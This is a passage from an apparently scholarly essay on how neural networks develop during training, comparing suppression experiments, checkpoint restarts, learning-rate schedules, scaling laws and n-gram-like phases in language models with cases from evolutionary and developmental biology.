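| Left alone | 1.77, then 1.55 | 0.74, then 0.75 | 0.74, then 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39, then 2.17 | 0.74, then 0.77 | 0.59, then 0.63 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02, then 1.76 | 0.67, then 0.62 | 0.69, then 0.73 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps only | 1.75, then 1.55 | 0.75, then 0.76 | 0.74, then 0.75 |

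Suppression throughout training removed the sharp rises in both syntactic attention and grammar scores. The penalty also raised the model's loss, but general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the result, because the runs with encouragement had an even higher loss and their grammar didn't suffer. When Chen and colleagues shifted the time at which the structure appeared, the rise in grammar still came after it. Any shared cause of the two rises would have to respond to the penalty in the same way as the structure does.

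Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the true cause might be something strongly associated with syntactic attention. Grammatical partners are often close together in a sentence, and the suppressed models paid less attention to nearby words in general, so grammatical ability may depend more on access to nearby words than on specialised heads. They also call the structure "necessary" for grammatical ability, which is too strong, because a model that scores 0.62 or 0.67 where guessing scores 0.50 has learned some grammar without it.

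A gentler way to suppress a structure is to change the training data instead of the loss. In 2026, Wang and Murfet delayed or prevented the formation of the induction circuit by giving less weight to certain examples. This avoids penalising the model for using particular words, but those examples may also teach it other things.

The BERT experiments also revealed a strategy that competes with syntactic attention. When Chen and colleagues used a penalty to suppress syntactic attention, the loss began to fall sharply at around step 6,000, well before the usual sharp fall, apparently because the model was learning to use distant context. When they lifted the penalty at step 3,000, before this fall, syntactic attention formed sooner and more strongly than in ordinary runs. The loss was slightly lower at step 100,000, but the advantage had gone by step 300,000. When they kept the penalty on for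 much longer, the sharp rise in syntactic attention never came. Lifting it during the early fall in loss left the model worse on every measure than lifting it before or after.

The same intervention had different effects depending on when it ended. Checkpoints from an ordinary run could not have shown this, because the competing strategy had no visible onset of its own in such a run.

### Neurons that matter only at the start

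Networks that classify images often contain neurons that respond strongly to one class, such as cats, and weakly to all the others. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, measured this with an index:

selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

Here a is the neuron's average activity for its favourite class and b is its average for the rest. A neuron that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8, while one that responds equally to all classes scores 0.

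Researchers had already switched off selective neurons in trained networks, with conflicting results. Leavitt and Morcos explain why such experiments can't show whether a network needs selectivity. Other neurons may duplicate the removed one, which hides its importance. The rest of the network also adjusted to that neuron during training, so if performance drops when it is removed, that doesn't prove that a network trained without it would have done worse.

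They therefore added a term for average selectivity to the loss, much as Chen and colleagues later did for attention. In ResNet18, an image classifier trained on small photographs, discouraging selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. In a smaller network trained on different images, cutting selectivity to two-fifths of its usual level had no effect on accuracy, and cutting it to about a twentieth lowered accuracy by around 2%. Encouraging selectivity made every network worse. They also checked whether the networks had merely spread the same selectivity across combinations of neurons, and the networks mostly had not.

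Saphra cites this work in the Quanta interview as a case where an obvious structure might be vestigial, or might even hold the model back. But a vestige must once have had a use, and suppressing the structure throughout training can't show whether it did. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023), which Leavitt and Morcos co-authored, examined the timing in ResNet-50, a larger network, over 90 epochs (passes through the training data).

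In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch and fell over the next few, though not to zero. Disabling the most selective neurons did more damage in the first epochs than later. When Ranadive and colleagues strongly penalised selectivity from the start of training, the network was clearly less accurate. When they applied the same penalty from the end of the first epoch, or from the fifth, it was about as accurate as a network trained without the penalty. The last layers, by contrast, needed selective neurons throughout training.

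This is the vestigial pattern from the table, and the closest biological match comes from development. Before birth, a baby's blood mostly bypasses the lungs through a short vessel called the ductus arteriosus. The vessel normally closes within days of birth and shrinks to a cord of tissue. Someone who studied only adults would find that the cord carries no blood, but not why it is there. Like the cord, the selective neurons seem to be left over from an earlier stage of the same individual, whereas a whale's pelvis is left over from its ancestors.

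The evidence that selectivity serves a function early in training has weaknesses. A mild penalty on selectivity from the start did no harm, and a strong one may disrupt a nearly random network for reasons unrelated to selectivity. At every epoch, disabling randomly chosen neurons in these layers hurt more than disabling the most selective ones. When the researchers switched the penalty off after the first few epochs, the network slowly recovered over the next 20 or more. Early selectivity seems to help learning, but a network trained without it at first can still catch up.

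The attention heads that Trott disabled at every checkpoint show the reverse pattern. They mattered only later in training, as one would expect if they contributed to the model's performance. In larger models, these heads also kept working when the helpful word changed its position or part of speech, so they may do something more general than those in small models, such as linking nouns to whatever modifies them. But Trott's experiment, like the earlier ones on selective neurons, tests only what a model uses at a given checkpoint. To find out whether the model needed the heads in order to learn, researchers would have to train it without letting them form.

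The appearance of attention heads during training can have effects that differ from what those heads do in the finished model. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025), Aoyama and Wilcox asked why language models' predictions match human reading behaviour increasingly well at first, then stop improving or get worse. They traced the turning point to the sudden appearance of specialised attention heads. This transition changed how the model learned afterwards, so that further training kept making the match worse. The attention patterns themselves did not cause the decline, so disabling heads in a finished model would not reveal this kind of effect.

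### Bacteria from the freezer

Palaeontologists can't revive a fossil to see whether its descendants would evolve the same way again, but microbiologists can do this with bacteria. In 1988, Lenski started 12 identical populations of *Escherichia coli*. Researchers have kept them growing since then, with some interruptions, and freeze a sample of each every 500 generations. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, call these samples "frozen fossil records". They are much closer to checkpoints than bones in rock are, because the cells revive when thawed and can continue evolving from where they stopped.

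The bacteria live on a small amount of glucose. Their flasks also contain plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't grow on when oxygen is present. After more than 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to grow on citrate under these conditions. By 2018, none of the other 11 had done so, as Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) noted in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*.

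The ability probably either came from one extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or depended on earlier mutations that only this population had accumulated. These explanations predict different results if evolution starts again from frozen samples. A rare mutation should be as likely in descendants of early samples as in descendants of late ones. If earlier mutations were needed, only samples from after those mutations should produce the ability at an appreciable rate.

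Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski published the test in 2008. They revived bacteria from many points in the population's history and ran three experiments, with 72, 340 and 2,800 populations. Citrate users evolved in four, five and eight populations respectively, and all 17 came from samples taken at generation 20,000 or later. They also searched 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain and found no citrate users. Some change before generation 20,000 had evidently made the ability more likely to evolve.

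The replays showed roughly when the odds changed, but not why. Later experiments, summarised in a review by Blount and colleagues, found a more complicated history than gaining a missing part. Citrate use would have been slightly beneficial even to the original strain. But early on, mutations that improved growth on glucose were so much more beneficial that competitors carrying them would have displaced any rare citrate user. Those mutations then made citrate use harmful. Between about generations 10,000 and 29,000, other mutations made it slightly beneficial again, and by then competition had eased enough for the first weak citrate users to survive and improve.

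Part of this explanation has no equivalent in an ordinary training run, because the network doesn't compete with other networks. Strategies within a network can compete, as they did in BERT, but they share a single set of weights. The method doesn't depend on competition, though, and transfers well.

In another of the 12 populations, a lineage that was less fit than its rival eventually won. Replays from early samples showed that it was more likely to produce highly beneficial mutations later. A checkpoint's current score may likewise be a poor guide to its later performance. The BERT models with encouraged syntactic attention showed the opposite pattern, ahead early in training and behind later, although in their case the added term stayed on throughout.

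### Restarting a network from a checkpoint

Blount and colleagues distinguish two senses in which biologists call an outcome contingent. In the first, identical starting points can lead to different results. In the second, a result depends on particular earlier events. Suppression experiments test the second. Researchers can test the first by copying a checkpoint and training the copies on the same data in different orders.

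Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, did this with image classifiers. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and trained each to the end with a different data order and different random alterations to the images. Then they mixed the final weights W₁ and W₂ in varying proportions:

W(α) = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂

At α = 0.5, for example, every weight is the average of its values in the two copies. If the error stays about the same along the line between the copies, they lie in one connected region of good settings, but if it rises in between, a barrier separates them. The height of the barrier is the highest error along the line minus the average error of the two copies, and Frankle and colleagues treated anything under two percentage points as no barrier. If both copies misclassify 8% of images and the worst mixture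 misclassifies 30%, the barrier is 22 points, and the two data orders have led to separate solutions.

When the copies split at the random starting weights, all but the smallest network had barriers, and the worst mixtures did no better than guessing. The barriers disappeared when the copies split later. On small images, this happened after 2,000 steps (3% of training) for ResNet-20 and 1,000 steps (1.5%) for VGG-16. On a much bigger collection of photographs, it happened after 20% of training for ResNet-50 and 16% for Inception-v3, which are larger networks.

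Frankle and colleagues tested whether the result arose because copies made later have less training left in which to drift apart. In ResNet-20 and VGG-16, they gave every copy a full-length run after the split, whatever the value of k, and the barriers disappeared at the same points as before.

In 2025 Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues reported a similar pattern in *The Butterfly Effect*. Tiny changes to the weights very early in training made otherwise identical runs diverge, but this sensitivity faded quickly. Developers of large language models rely on something like this later stability when they average branches of a run, as the OLMo 2 team did. Averaging would not work if high barriers separated the branches.

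Once the barrier has gone, data order no longer affects which connected region the run will end in, but models within that region can still differ. Kuditipudi and colleagues, for example, told the OLMo 2 branches apart by their text. The result also holds only for the rest of the same training run. Training on a new task can separate models into different regions, as fine-tuning did for the clusters of text classifiers in The Gradient.

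Conversely, an ability may be certain to appear long before the region is fixed. Trott describes a 2025 study in which Fehlauer and colleagues compared Pythia models trained from different starting weights on the same data in the same order. The models' predictions converged early, diverged, and then slowly converged again, especially in the larger ones. Trott saw a similar pattern in how Pythia models choose between "I gave him the ball" and "I gave the ball to him". Networks that start from different random weights usually have barriers between them, so they can behave similarly without sharing a region.

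A closer equivalent of the citrate experiment would therefore count how many copies of a model develop an ability instead of measuring barriers. Researchers would restart many copies from each of several checkpoints, train them on different data orders, and record which ones developed the ability and when. If copies from step 5,000 rarely developed it and copies from step 6,000 nearly always did, something in those 1,000 steps would have made the ability more likely to develop. Researchers could then suppress a candidate structure in copies from before and after those steps. If suppression prevented the ability only in the earlier copies, the structure would look like a prerequisite for learning it. If suppression also removed the ability from the later copies, the model would seem to still be using the structure.

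The main obstacle is the number of runs needed. If none of ten copies develops an ability, the true chance for each could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence, and every copy has to train long enough for the ability to have a fair chance of appearing. Blount, Borland and Lenski needed more than 3,000 populations to see 17 successes. Abilities that nearly always appear need far fewer copies, but checkpoints from a few ordinary runs already give a reliable order for those. Missing optimizer states are a smaller problem here than for reconstructing a run exactly, because the copies only have to be comparable with one another.

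## Why an unfinished large model is not a small finished one

Palaeontologists gave three separate names to dinosaurs with oddly ornamented skulls that lived in western North America near the end of the Cretaceous period. *Pachycephalosaurus* had a thick dome of bone on its head, edged with blunt knobs. *Stygimoloch* had a narrower dome with long horns behind it, and *Dracorex* had horns but no dome. *Extreme Cranial Ontogeny in the Upper Cretaceous Dinosaur Pachycephalosaurus* (Horner and Goodwin, 2009) argued that the three were a single species at different ages.

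People who compare neural networks can make a similar mistake. A large model early in training and a small finished model may have the same loss and even make similar predictions, but they will respond differently to more training.

### Three names for one dinosaur

Horner and Goodwin examined 21 skulls and pieces of skull. Skull length increases in the order they propose, from 42 cm in *Dracorex* to 60 cm in the largest *Pachycephalosaurus*. But a small species would also have a short skull, so they looked for signs that the smaller animals were still growing. A CT scan of one *Stygimoloch* dome showed an open suture, a seam where skull bones grow, that was invisible from outside. Under the microscope, another *Stygimoloch* dome was full of channels for blood vessels, which is typical of fast-growing bone, while an adult *Pachycephalosaurus* dome was much denser.

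The horns were harder to explain. The longest horn is about 7 cm in *Dracorex*, more than 10 cm in one *Stygimoloch*, and about 4 cm in the adult. If these animals belong to one species, the horns must grow and then shrink. Horner and Goodwin cut through three *Stygimoloch*-type horns and found that one had been growing when the animal died, while the other two had been wearing away. Three horns is a small sample, but if these were separate species, there would be no reason to expect their horns to shrink.

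Later finds supported the growth series. *Cranial Ontogeny in Stegoceras validum* (Schott, Evans and colleagues, 2011) used a large sample of a related dinosaur to test whether flat-headed young grew into domed adults. *The Early Expression of Squamosal Horns and Parietal Ornamentation* (Goodwin and Evans, 2016) described even younger *Pachycephalosaurus* fossils, including a piece of skull roof nearly identical to that of *Dracorex*.

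The main objection is that *Stygimoloch* and *Pachycephalosaurus* may have lived at different times. In 2017 Denver Fowler noted that the *Stygimoloch* fossils with reliable positions all come from the upper part of the Hell Creek rocks, while the *Pachycephalosaurus* fossils come from the lower part. *Stygimoloch* may therefore be a later species whose known specimens happen to be young. Evans, who had worked on both supporting studies, accepted it as separate in 2021. Moore, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *The Ontogenetically Youngest Known Pachycephalosaur*, also treat *Stygimoloch* as a species but put "*Dracorex*" in quotation marks. According to the Natural History Museum's *Stygimoloch* page, however, most scientists now think *Stygimoloch* was a younger *Pachycephalosaurus*. Woodruff, Woodward and colleagues (2026), in *The first occurrence of a probable pachycephalosaurian hyoid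 element*, still call the classification of *Dracorex* debated.

Showing that an animal was still growing doesn't settle which species it belonged to. A small species can also be mistaken for the young of a larger one. Many palaeontologists took some small tyrannosaurs for young *Tyrannosaurus rex*. In 2025 Lindsay Zanno and James Napoli described one whose leg bones had the closely packed outer layers that form when growth ends, and assigned it to a separate, smaller dinosaur, *Nanotyrannus*. They also removed two still-growing specimens from *T. rex*, partly because the specimens didn't fit its growth curve. *Prolonged growth and extended subadult development in the Tyrannosaurus rex species complex* reports the same mismatch but proposes testing other explanations as well.

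### Clusters that could have been stages

Saphra and her co-authors had to rule out the same kind of mistake for the clusters of text classifiers she describes in The Gradient. If one cluster had held only models at an earlier stage of training, more training would have moved them all into the other cluster.

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied copies of BERT, each fine-tuned on one of three tasks. Within a task, the copies differed only in the seed, which set the order of the data and the starting weights of a small output layer. One task was to decide whether two questions from the website Quora meant the same thing. A model can often succeed by checking for shared words, but this fails on pairs such as "Can a dog hurt a cat?" and "Can a cat hurt a dog?". Some models did much better on such pairs than others.

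Juneja and colleagues grouped the models by the loss barriers on the straight lines between their weights. Their measure, the convexity gap, is the highest barrier on any stretch of such a line. For example, if the loss starts at 0.50, dips to 0.40, climbs back to 0.50, dips to 0.40 and ends at 0.50, there is no barrier between the two ends, but there is a barrier of 0.10 between the two dips, so the convexity gap is 0.10.

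On the Quora task, the models formed two clusters, and a model's cluster predicted well how it handled reordered questions. Juneja and colleagues then used checkpoints to track how the models moved during fine-tuning. Models near the edge of the worse cluster drifted towards the better one, so the difference between them and the better models was at least partly one of training stage. Models near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre. If the worse cluster had been only an early stage, its central models should also have been moving towards the better one.

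This is good evidence that the runs did not all follow one path at different speeds, though the central models might still have escaped in a much longer run. But Juneja and colleagues could observe the same model at several points in training, whereas Horner and Goodwin had to build a growth series from animals that each died at one age.

### Three ways to compare sizes

Biologists who study how proportions change with size, a subject called allometry, distinguish three comparisons. They can follow one individual as it grows, compare individuals of the same species and age, or compare adults of different species. All three often use the same equation:

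y = b xᵃ

Here x is the size of the body, y is the size of a part, and b is a constant. If the exponent a is 1, the part keeps the same proportion to the body. If a is less than 1, the part becomes relatively smaller as the body gets bigger.

The exponent can differ greatly between the three comparisons. Across mammal species, brain mass rises with body mass with an exponent of roughly 0.7, so a species ten times as heavy has a brain about five times as heavy. The exponent is usually much smaller among adults of one species. A six-year-old child weighs about 20 kg and already has about nine-tenths of an adult's brain mass. If the adult weighs 65 kg, the exponent for the rest of the child's growth is only about 0.09. Applying the cross-species exponent to the child would predict a brain 44% of adult size.

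Differences between ages are easy to confuse with differences between species. Moore and colleagues described the skeleton of a dome-headed dinosaur that was about 90 cm long and probably less than a year old. Its hind legs were relatively longer than those of adult dome-headed dinosaurs, which suggests that the legs grew more slowly than the rest of the body. But the researchers couldn't identify its species, so some of the difference may be due to species rather than age. They call the growth pattern probable, which seems right.

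In machine learning, the three comparisons correspond roughly to these:

| Biology | Machine learning | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| One individual as it grows | The loss curve of one run | Amount of training |
| Individuals of one species and age | Finished models of several sizes from one family | Number of weights |
| Adults of different species | Finished models from different families | Size, data, architecture and training recipe, often with some shared ancestry |

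The match is imperfect because an animal usually gets bigger as it develops, while a network keeps the same number of weights throughout an ordinary run. "Size" on a loss curve means the number of training steps or tokens. The middle row also requires models of the same "age", a condition Pythia meets unusually well because every size trained on the same tokens in the same order. Other developers may train their larger models on more text, so comparing their finished models varies both the number of weights and the amount of training.

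A 12-billion-weight Pythia model halfway through training differs from a finished one-billion-weight model in size, amount of training and learning rate.

### The learning rate in an unfinished run

Developers usually raise the learning rate η to a peak over a short warm-up and then lower it. For years, the most common way to lower it was along a cosine curve. If we ignore the warm-up, the rate at step t of a run planned to last T steps is:

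η(t) = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(πt/T))

Suppose the learning rate follows a cosine schedule that ends at 10% of its peak, as it does in Pythia. At the halfway point the cosine is zero, so the rate is 10% + 45% = 55% of the peak. In a run planned to be half as long, the rate would have fallen to 10% by that step. The full-length run is still at 23% three-quarters of the way through.

The learning rate matters because each batch of text gives a slightly different estimate of which way to move the weights. When the rate is high, errors in these estimates keep pushing the weights around, and the loss stays higher than it needs to be. In the simplest mathematical model, a bowl-shaped loss with constant random noise, the average excess loss is roughly proportional to the learning rate. Lowering the rate from 55% to 10% of its peak would remove about four-fifths of that excess. Real networks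 are more complicated, but their loss also tends to fall noticeably as the rate comes down.

Two models of the same size can differ even after training on the same amount of text. The halfway checkpoint of a 300-billion-token run will usually have a higher loss than the final checkpoint of a run planned for 150 billion, because its learning rate has not yet fallen as far. An ability that first becomes measurable near the end of a run may likewise appear because the learning rate fell, rather than because of anything in the last batches of text.

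The OLMo 2 7B model's score for writing everyday instructions doubled during mid-training. Its developers lowered the learning rate and switched to better text at the same time, so the scores alone can't show how much each change contributed.

### Kaplan, Hoffmann and the planned end of a run

Learning-rate schedules became part of a disagreement about how large a model should be. A developer with a fixed amount of computing power can train a large model on less text or a small model on more. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that most extra computing power should go into making the model larger. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much text.

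In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that a model's size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the computing power calls for roughly three times as much of each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same computing power.

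"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" attributes its disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues partly to their use of unfinished models. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long learning-rate schedule for all their models and took the results of shorter training from partway through those runs. The learning rate was still high at those checkpoints, so short training looked worse than it would have in a run planned to end there. Because this effect was largest at small computing budgets, it could distort the estimate of how the best model size grows with the budget.

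The criticism of unfinished checkpoints was sound, but it was not the main explanation for the discrepancy. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result and then removed the causes of the discrepancy one at a time. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the computation in the model's last layer, used too long a warm-up for small models, and not adjusted the optimizer settings to each model size. Correcting these brought the results into close agreement with Hoffmann's. Careful learning-rate decay was not essential. Unfinished checkpoints can show the right trend even when their losses are wrong, if the error is similar across the models being compared.

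Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted an equation that shows why equal loss doesn't make two models equivalent:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text, and the other letters are constants. The second term is the loss added by having too few weights, and the third is the loss added by having too little text.

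With the published constants, a model with one billion weights reaches a loss of about 2.30 after 300 billion tokens. A model with 12 billion weights reaches the same loss after about 36 billion tokens. The small model's size accounts for 58% of its loss above E. The large model's size accounts for only 25%, and the rest comes from a lack of text. Additional text would therefore help the large model considerably more.

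These figures are illustrative, because a later re-analysis revised the constants. The equation also applies to runs whose schedule matches their length, so a 12-billion-weight model on a longer schedule would need more than 36 billion tokens to reach the same loss.

### Finishing a run early

In 1912 the biologist Friedrich Gudernatsch fed thyroid gland to young tadpoles, and they turned into miniature frogs weeks early. Developers can similarly finish a checkpoint early if they keep the learning rate constant after the warm-up and lower it to near zero only over the last part of the run. Since the constant stretch doesn't depend on a planned end, they can copy any checkpoint from it and lower the copy's rate over a short extra stretch to get a finished model, while the original run continues unaffected.

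The developers of MiniCPM, a family of small language models, helped popularise this schedule in 2024. The same year, Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues compared it with cosine schedules in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* and found that it performed about as well when the final decay took up around 10% to 20% of training.

The saving can be large. Suppose a researcher wants models of one size trained on 100, 200 and 300 billion tokens. Three separate cosine runs would take 600 billion tokens. If the learning rate instead stays constant and decays only over the last fifth of each run, the three runs can share one constant stretch of 240 billion tokens, with separate decay branches of 20, 40 and 60 billion, for a total of 360 billion.

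The method can also separate the effects of the learning rate from those of more training. A researcher can make two copies of a checkpoint and train both on the same additional text, lowering the rate in only one. If an ability appears only in that copy, the falling rate brought it out, but if it appears in both, the extra text was enough. A large model that finishes early is still large. Gudernatsch's frogs were tiny because they stopped growing early, whereas the model has all its weights and has only seen less text.

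### When checkpoints are the better predictors

An unfinished model is a poor substitute for a small finished one, but it can be better evidence of how a large model will turn out. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas tested this for loss in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024). They collected results from 485 published models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws, each predicting a large model's loss from smaller or less trained models.

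Fits that included intermediate checkpoints were substantially more accurate than fits to final losses alone, despite the differences in learning rate. The best predictions came within about 4% of the true loss. Choshen and colleagues recommend discarding checkpoints from the first 10 billion tokens, where the loss is noisy and doesn't follow the same curve. The method works because the equation includes how much text each checkpoint has seen, which distinguishes an unfinished large model from a smaller finished one.

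Later researchers have also tried to account for the learning rate. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) added terms for the drop in loss that comes from lowering the rate. Once fitted to a few schedules, its formula accurately predicted the loss curves of others, including longer ones. A formula like this could estimate how much of the gap between a checkpoint and a finished model is due to the learning rate.

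Memorisation is harder to predict, because a developer needs to know which passages a model will memorise, not just how many. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues tried to forecast this for Pythia's 12-billion-weight model. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given 32 tokens of it, could reproduce the next 32 exactly.

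The 12-billion-weight Pythia model memorised about 95% of the passages that the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million weights, had memorised. But these made up less than a fifth of all the passages the larger model memorised. Even the 6.9-billion-weight model missed more than a fifth of them. Forecasting a large model's memorisation from a smaller one is of little use to a developer worried about private data if the forecast misses many passages, even when the passages it does identify are nearly all correct.

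In their case for studying training, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) note that intermediate checkpoints of the large model did better than smaller finished models. This makes sense because a checkpoint has as many weights as the final model, and the final model is trained from those weights. A small model can't hold as much and starts from different random weights.

A checkpoint has its own limits. It can't have memorised a private document that appears only later in the run. Biderman, Khan and colleagues also cite work showing that models absorb new text most readily about 10% to 20% of the way through training, that they gradually forget earlier passages unless they see them again, and that memorisation jumps near the end. An early checkpoint would miss that jump. The 2023 study concluded that its forecasts weren't good enough, and Biderman, Khan and colleagues still list the problem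 as open.

Checkpoints have less of an advantage for deciding only which of two training recipes is better. In *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson, Tai and colleagues trained models of many sizes on 25 different collections of text. Ranking the collections by the results of 150-million-weight models correctly predicted which of two collections would be better for a billion-weight model about 80% of the time. Intermediate checkpoints were about as useful as finished models trained with the same amount of compute. A ranking can still be right when errors affect all the models in a similar way, but the same errors would make a forecast about a particular private document wrong.

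## Whether training repeats the history of earlier models

A half-trained large model can make very similar predictions to a fully trained small one, though the two are not equivalent. Even earlier in training, language models predict words much as the simple statistical models of past decades did. These similarities could be read as evidence that a network repeats the history of its field, passing through the states of older and smaller models before it reaches its final state. Biologists once believed something similar about embryos, and their reasons for giving it up are useful for judging the claim about networks.

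### Haeckel, von Baer and Gould

In 1866 the German zoologist Ernst Haeckel proposed that ontogeny is a short, rapid repetition of phylogeny. Under this theory, called recapitulation, an embryo passes through the adult forms of its ancestors in the order they lived. For example, a human embryo has grooves in its neck that look like a fish's gill slits, and Haeckel took them to represent an adult, fish-like ancestor. If he was right, biologists could work out a species' ancestry by watching its embryo grow.

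Karl Ernst von Baer had already rejected an older version of this idea in 1828. He proposed four laws instead:

1. Features shared by a large group of animals appear in the embryo before features of smaller groups within it.
2. More specialised forms develop out of more general ones, until the most specialised form appears.
3. An embryo doesn't pass through the forms of other animals but grows steadily more different from them.
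4. The embryo of a higher animal never resembles the adult of another animal, only its embryo.

A chick embryo, for instance, is first recognisable as a vertebrate, then as a bird, and only later as a chicken. Both theories allow human and fish embryos to look alike, so the neck grooves they share don't show which theory is right. But the human grooves match those of a fish embryo rather than an adult fish, as von Baer's laws predict. The surrounding tissue develops into gills in a fish and into parts of the jaw, ear and throat in a human.

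Recapitulation failed as a law because it has too many exceptions. A bird embryo feeds from a yolk sac, which no adult ancestor had. Fish had teeth long before muscular tongues evolved, but a mammal embryo forms its tongue before its teeth. Haeckel knew of such cases and treated them as later disturbances of the record. In the early twentieth century, genetics gave biologists a reason to expect them, because a mutation can change any stage of development, not just the last.

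In his 1977 book *Ontogeny and Phylogeny*, Stephen Jay Gould accepted a narrower claim, that recapitulation can happen when evolution adds new steps at the end of development and the earlier steps shorten to make room. A young flounder has an eye on each side of its head, like other fish, and then one eye moves across to join the other. Fossil relatives from about 50 million years ago had one eye partway across as adults, so the flounder passes through something like an ancestral adult form.

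Changes in developmental timing break the pattern. The axolotl, a salamander, breeds while it still has the feathery larval gills that its ancestors lost as they matured. The adult axolotl therefore resembles its ancestors' young, the reverse of what Haeckel's law predicts.

Von Baer's laws have exceptions too. Vertebrate embryos form the notochord, a stiffening rod along the back, before they form the heart. But the heart is the more general feature, since many animals without backbones also have one.

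To recapitulate the history of earlier models, a neural network would have to pass through a series of stages in training that resemble those models. It would also have to descend from them, and the descent would have to explain the resemblance.

### How early transformers resemble n-gram models

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words, so "the cat sat" is a 3-gram. An n-gram model predicts the next word by counting:

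P(sat | the cat) = count("the cat sat") / count("the cat")

If "the cat" occurs 1,000 times in the training text and "sat" comes next 80 times, a 3-gram model gives "sat" a probability of 8% after "the cat". A 1-gram, or unigram, model ignores context and gives each word a probability equal to its overall frequency. A 5-gram model uses the previous four words, but most five-word sequences never occur in the training text, so it often falls back on shorter ones. The mathematics goes back to Andrei Markov in 1913 and Claude Shannon in 1948, and n-gram models were standard in speech recognition and translation until neural networks replaced them.

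The 2024 work that Trott describes is *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023), which found that language models came to resemble n-gram models of increasing length. Chang, Tu and Bergen trained five transformers with 124 million weights each, and the models' output shows the change. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens they produced were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of their passages contained the phrase "of the first". By step 10,000, they were writing sentences such as "This is a great way to make a difference in your life."

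Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) ran a much larger test in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, using 1,418 checkpoints of models with between 14 million and 12 billion weights. Most were transformers, but some used Mamba or RWKV, which handle context without attention heads. At each checkpoint, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to about 78,000 words in real sentences with those from n-gram models. In every kind of model, the correlations again peaked in order of n-gram length, up to five words. Larger models later moved further from the short n-grams than smaller ones did.

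Michaelov and colleagues also tried to predict each model's probabilities from a word's overall frequency, its 5-gram probability, and how close its meaning was to the words before it. When the influence of frequency was strongest, these three measures accounted for 86% to 98% of the variation. The share then dropped but never fell below half, even in the largest models. A transformer's output is therefore very close to a table of word frequencies at that early peak, while its later resemblance to a 5-gram model is much looser.

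Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021), in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, compared models on grammar instead of word probabilities. They tested checkpoints of small GPT-2 models on the 67 kinds of sentence pair in BLiMP and correlated each checkpoint's 67 scores with those of simpler models. At first, the GPT-2 scores were most like those of a bag-of-words model, which uses the preceding words but ignores their order, so it can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Later they were more like those of n-gram models. Later still, that similarity also faded, and the depth of a sentence's syntax tree predicted its difficulty for the GPT-2 models better than its length did.

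On one kind of pair, the GPT-2 models did well early in training and then got worse. A model can get all of these pairs right by always preferring words like "she" to words like "herself", a rule that an n-gram model easily learns. We would expect this decline if the GPT-2 models began with that rule and later stopped relying on it.

The same study shows that the likeness is limited. When a GPT-2 model reached the same average accuracy as a real 5-gram model, the two were still good and bad at different things, so the GPT-2 model had not become a 5-gram model even at that point. Two GPT-2 models of different sizes matched far better at equal accuracy, with a correlation above 0.9.

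### A shared order without descent

Transformers don't inherit anything from n-gram models that could produce these stages. A transformer starts with random weights, not a table of word counts. Researchers did carry over the task of predicting the next word, but the text and the learning method determine the order in which a network learns.

Some arithmetic shows why word frequency comes first. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 words and starts by giving them all the same probability. Imagine one adjustable number that raises the score of "the" in every context. The average slope of the loss for that number is:

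slope = average predicted probability − actual frequency

If "the" makes up 5% of the text, the slope is about −0.05. Another number might raise the score of "York" only after "New". If "New York" accounts for one word pair in 10,000, that number's slope is about −0.0001, so the pull towards learning this pattern is 500 times weaker. Adam narrows this gap by rescaling the slopes, but a rare pattern still provides fewer examples to learn from. To use longer sequences, a transformer also has to learn to pass information from one position to another.

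Michaelov and colleagues likewise suggest that the prediction task may be the main cause of the phases. Their best evidence comes from transformers, Mamba models and RWKV models that they trained on the same text in the same order. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of all these models correlated at 0.93 or higher, even across architectures. The Mamba and RWKV runs lasted only 4,000 steps, but that was long enough to include the n-gram phases.

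The history of the field also doesn't fit recapitulation. Recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time and keep a running summary, came between n-gram models and the transformer. If transformers repeated this history, they should go through an n-gram stage and then a recurrent one. Instead, RWKV, a recurrent network, goes through the same n-gram phases as a transformer.

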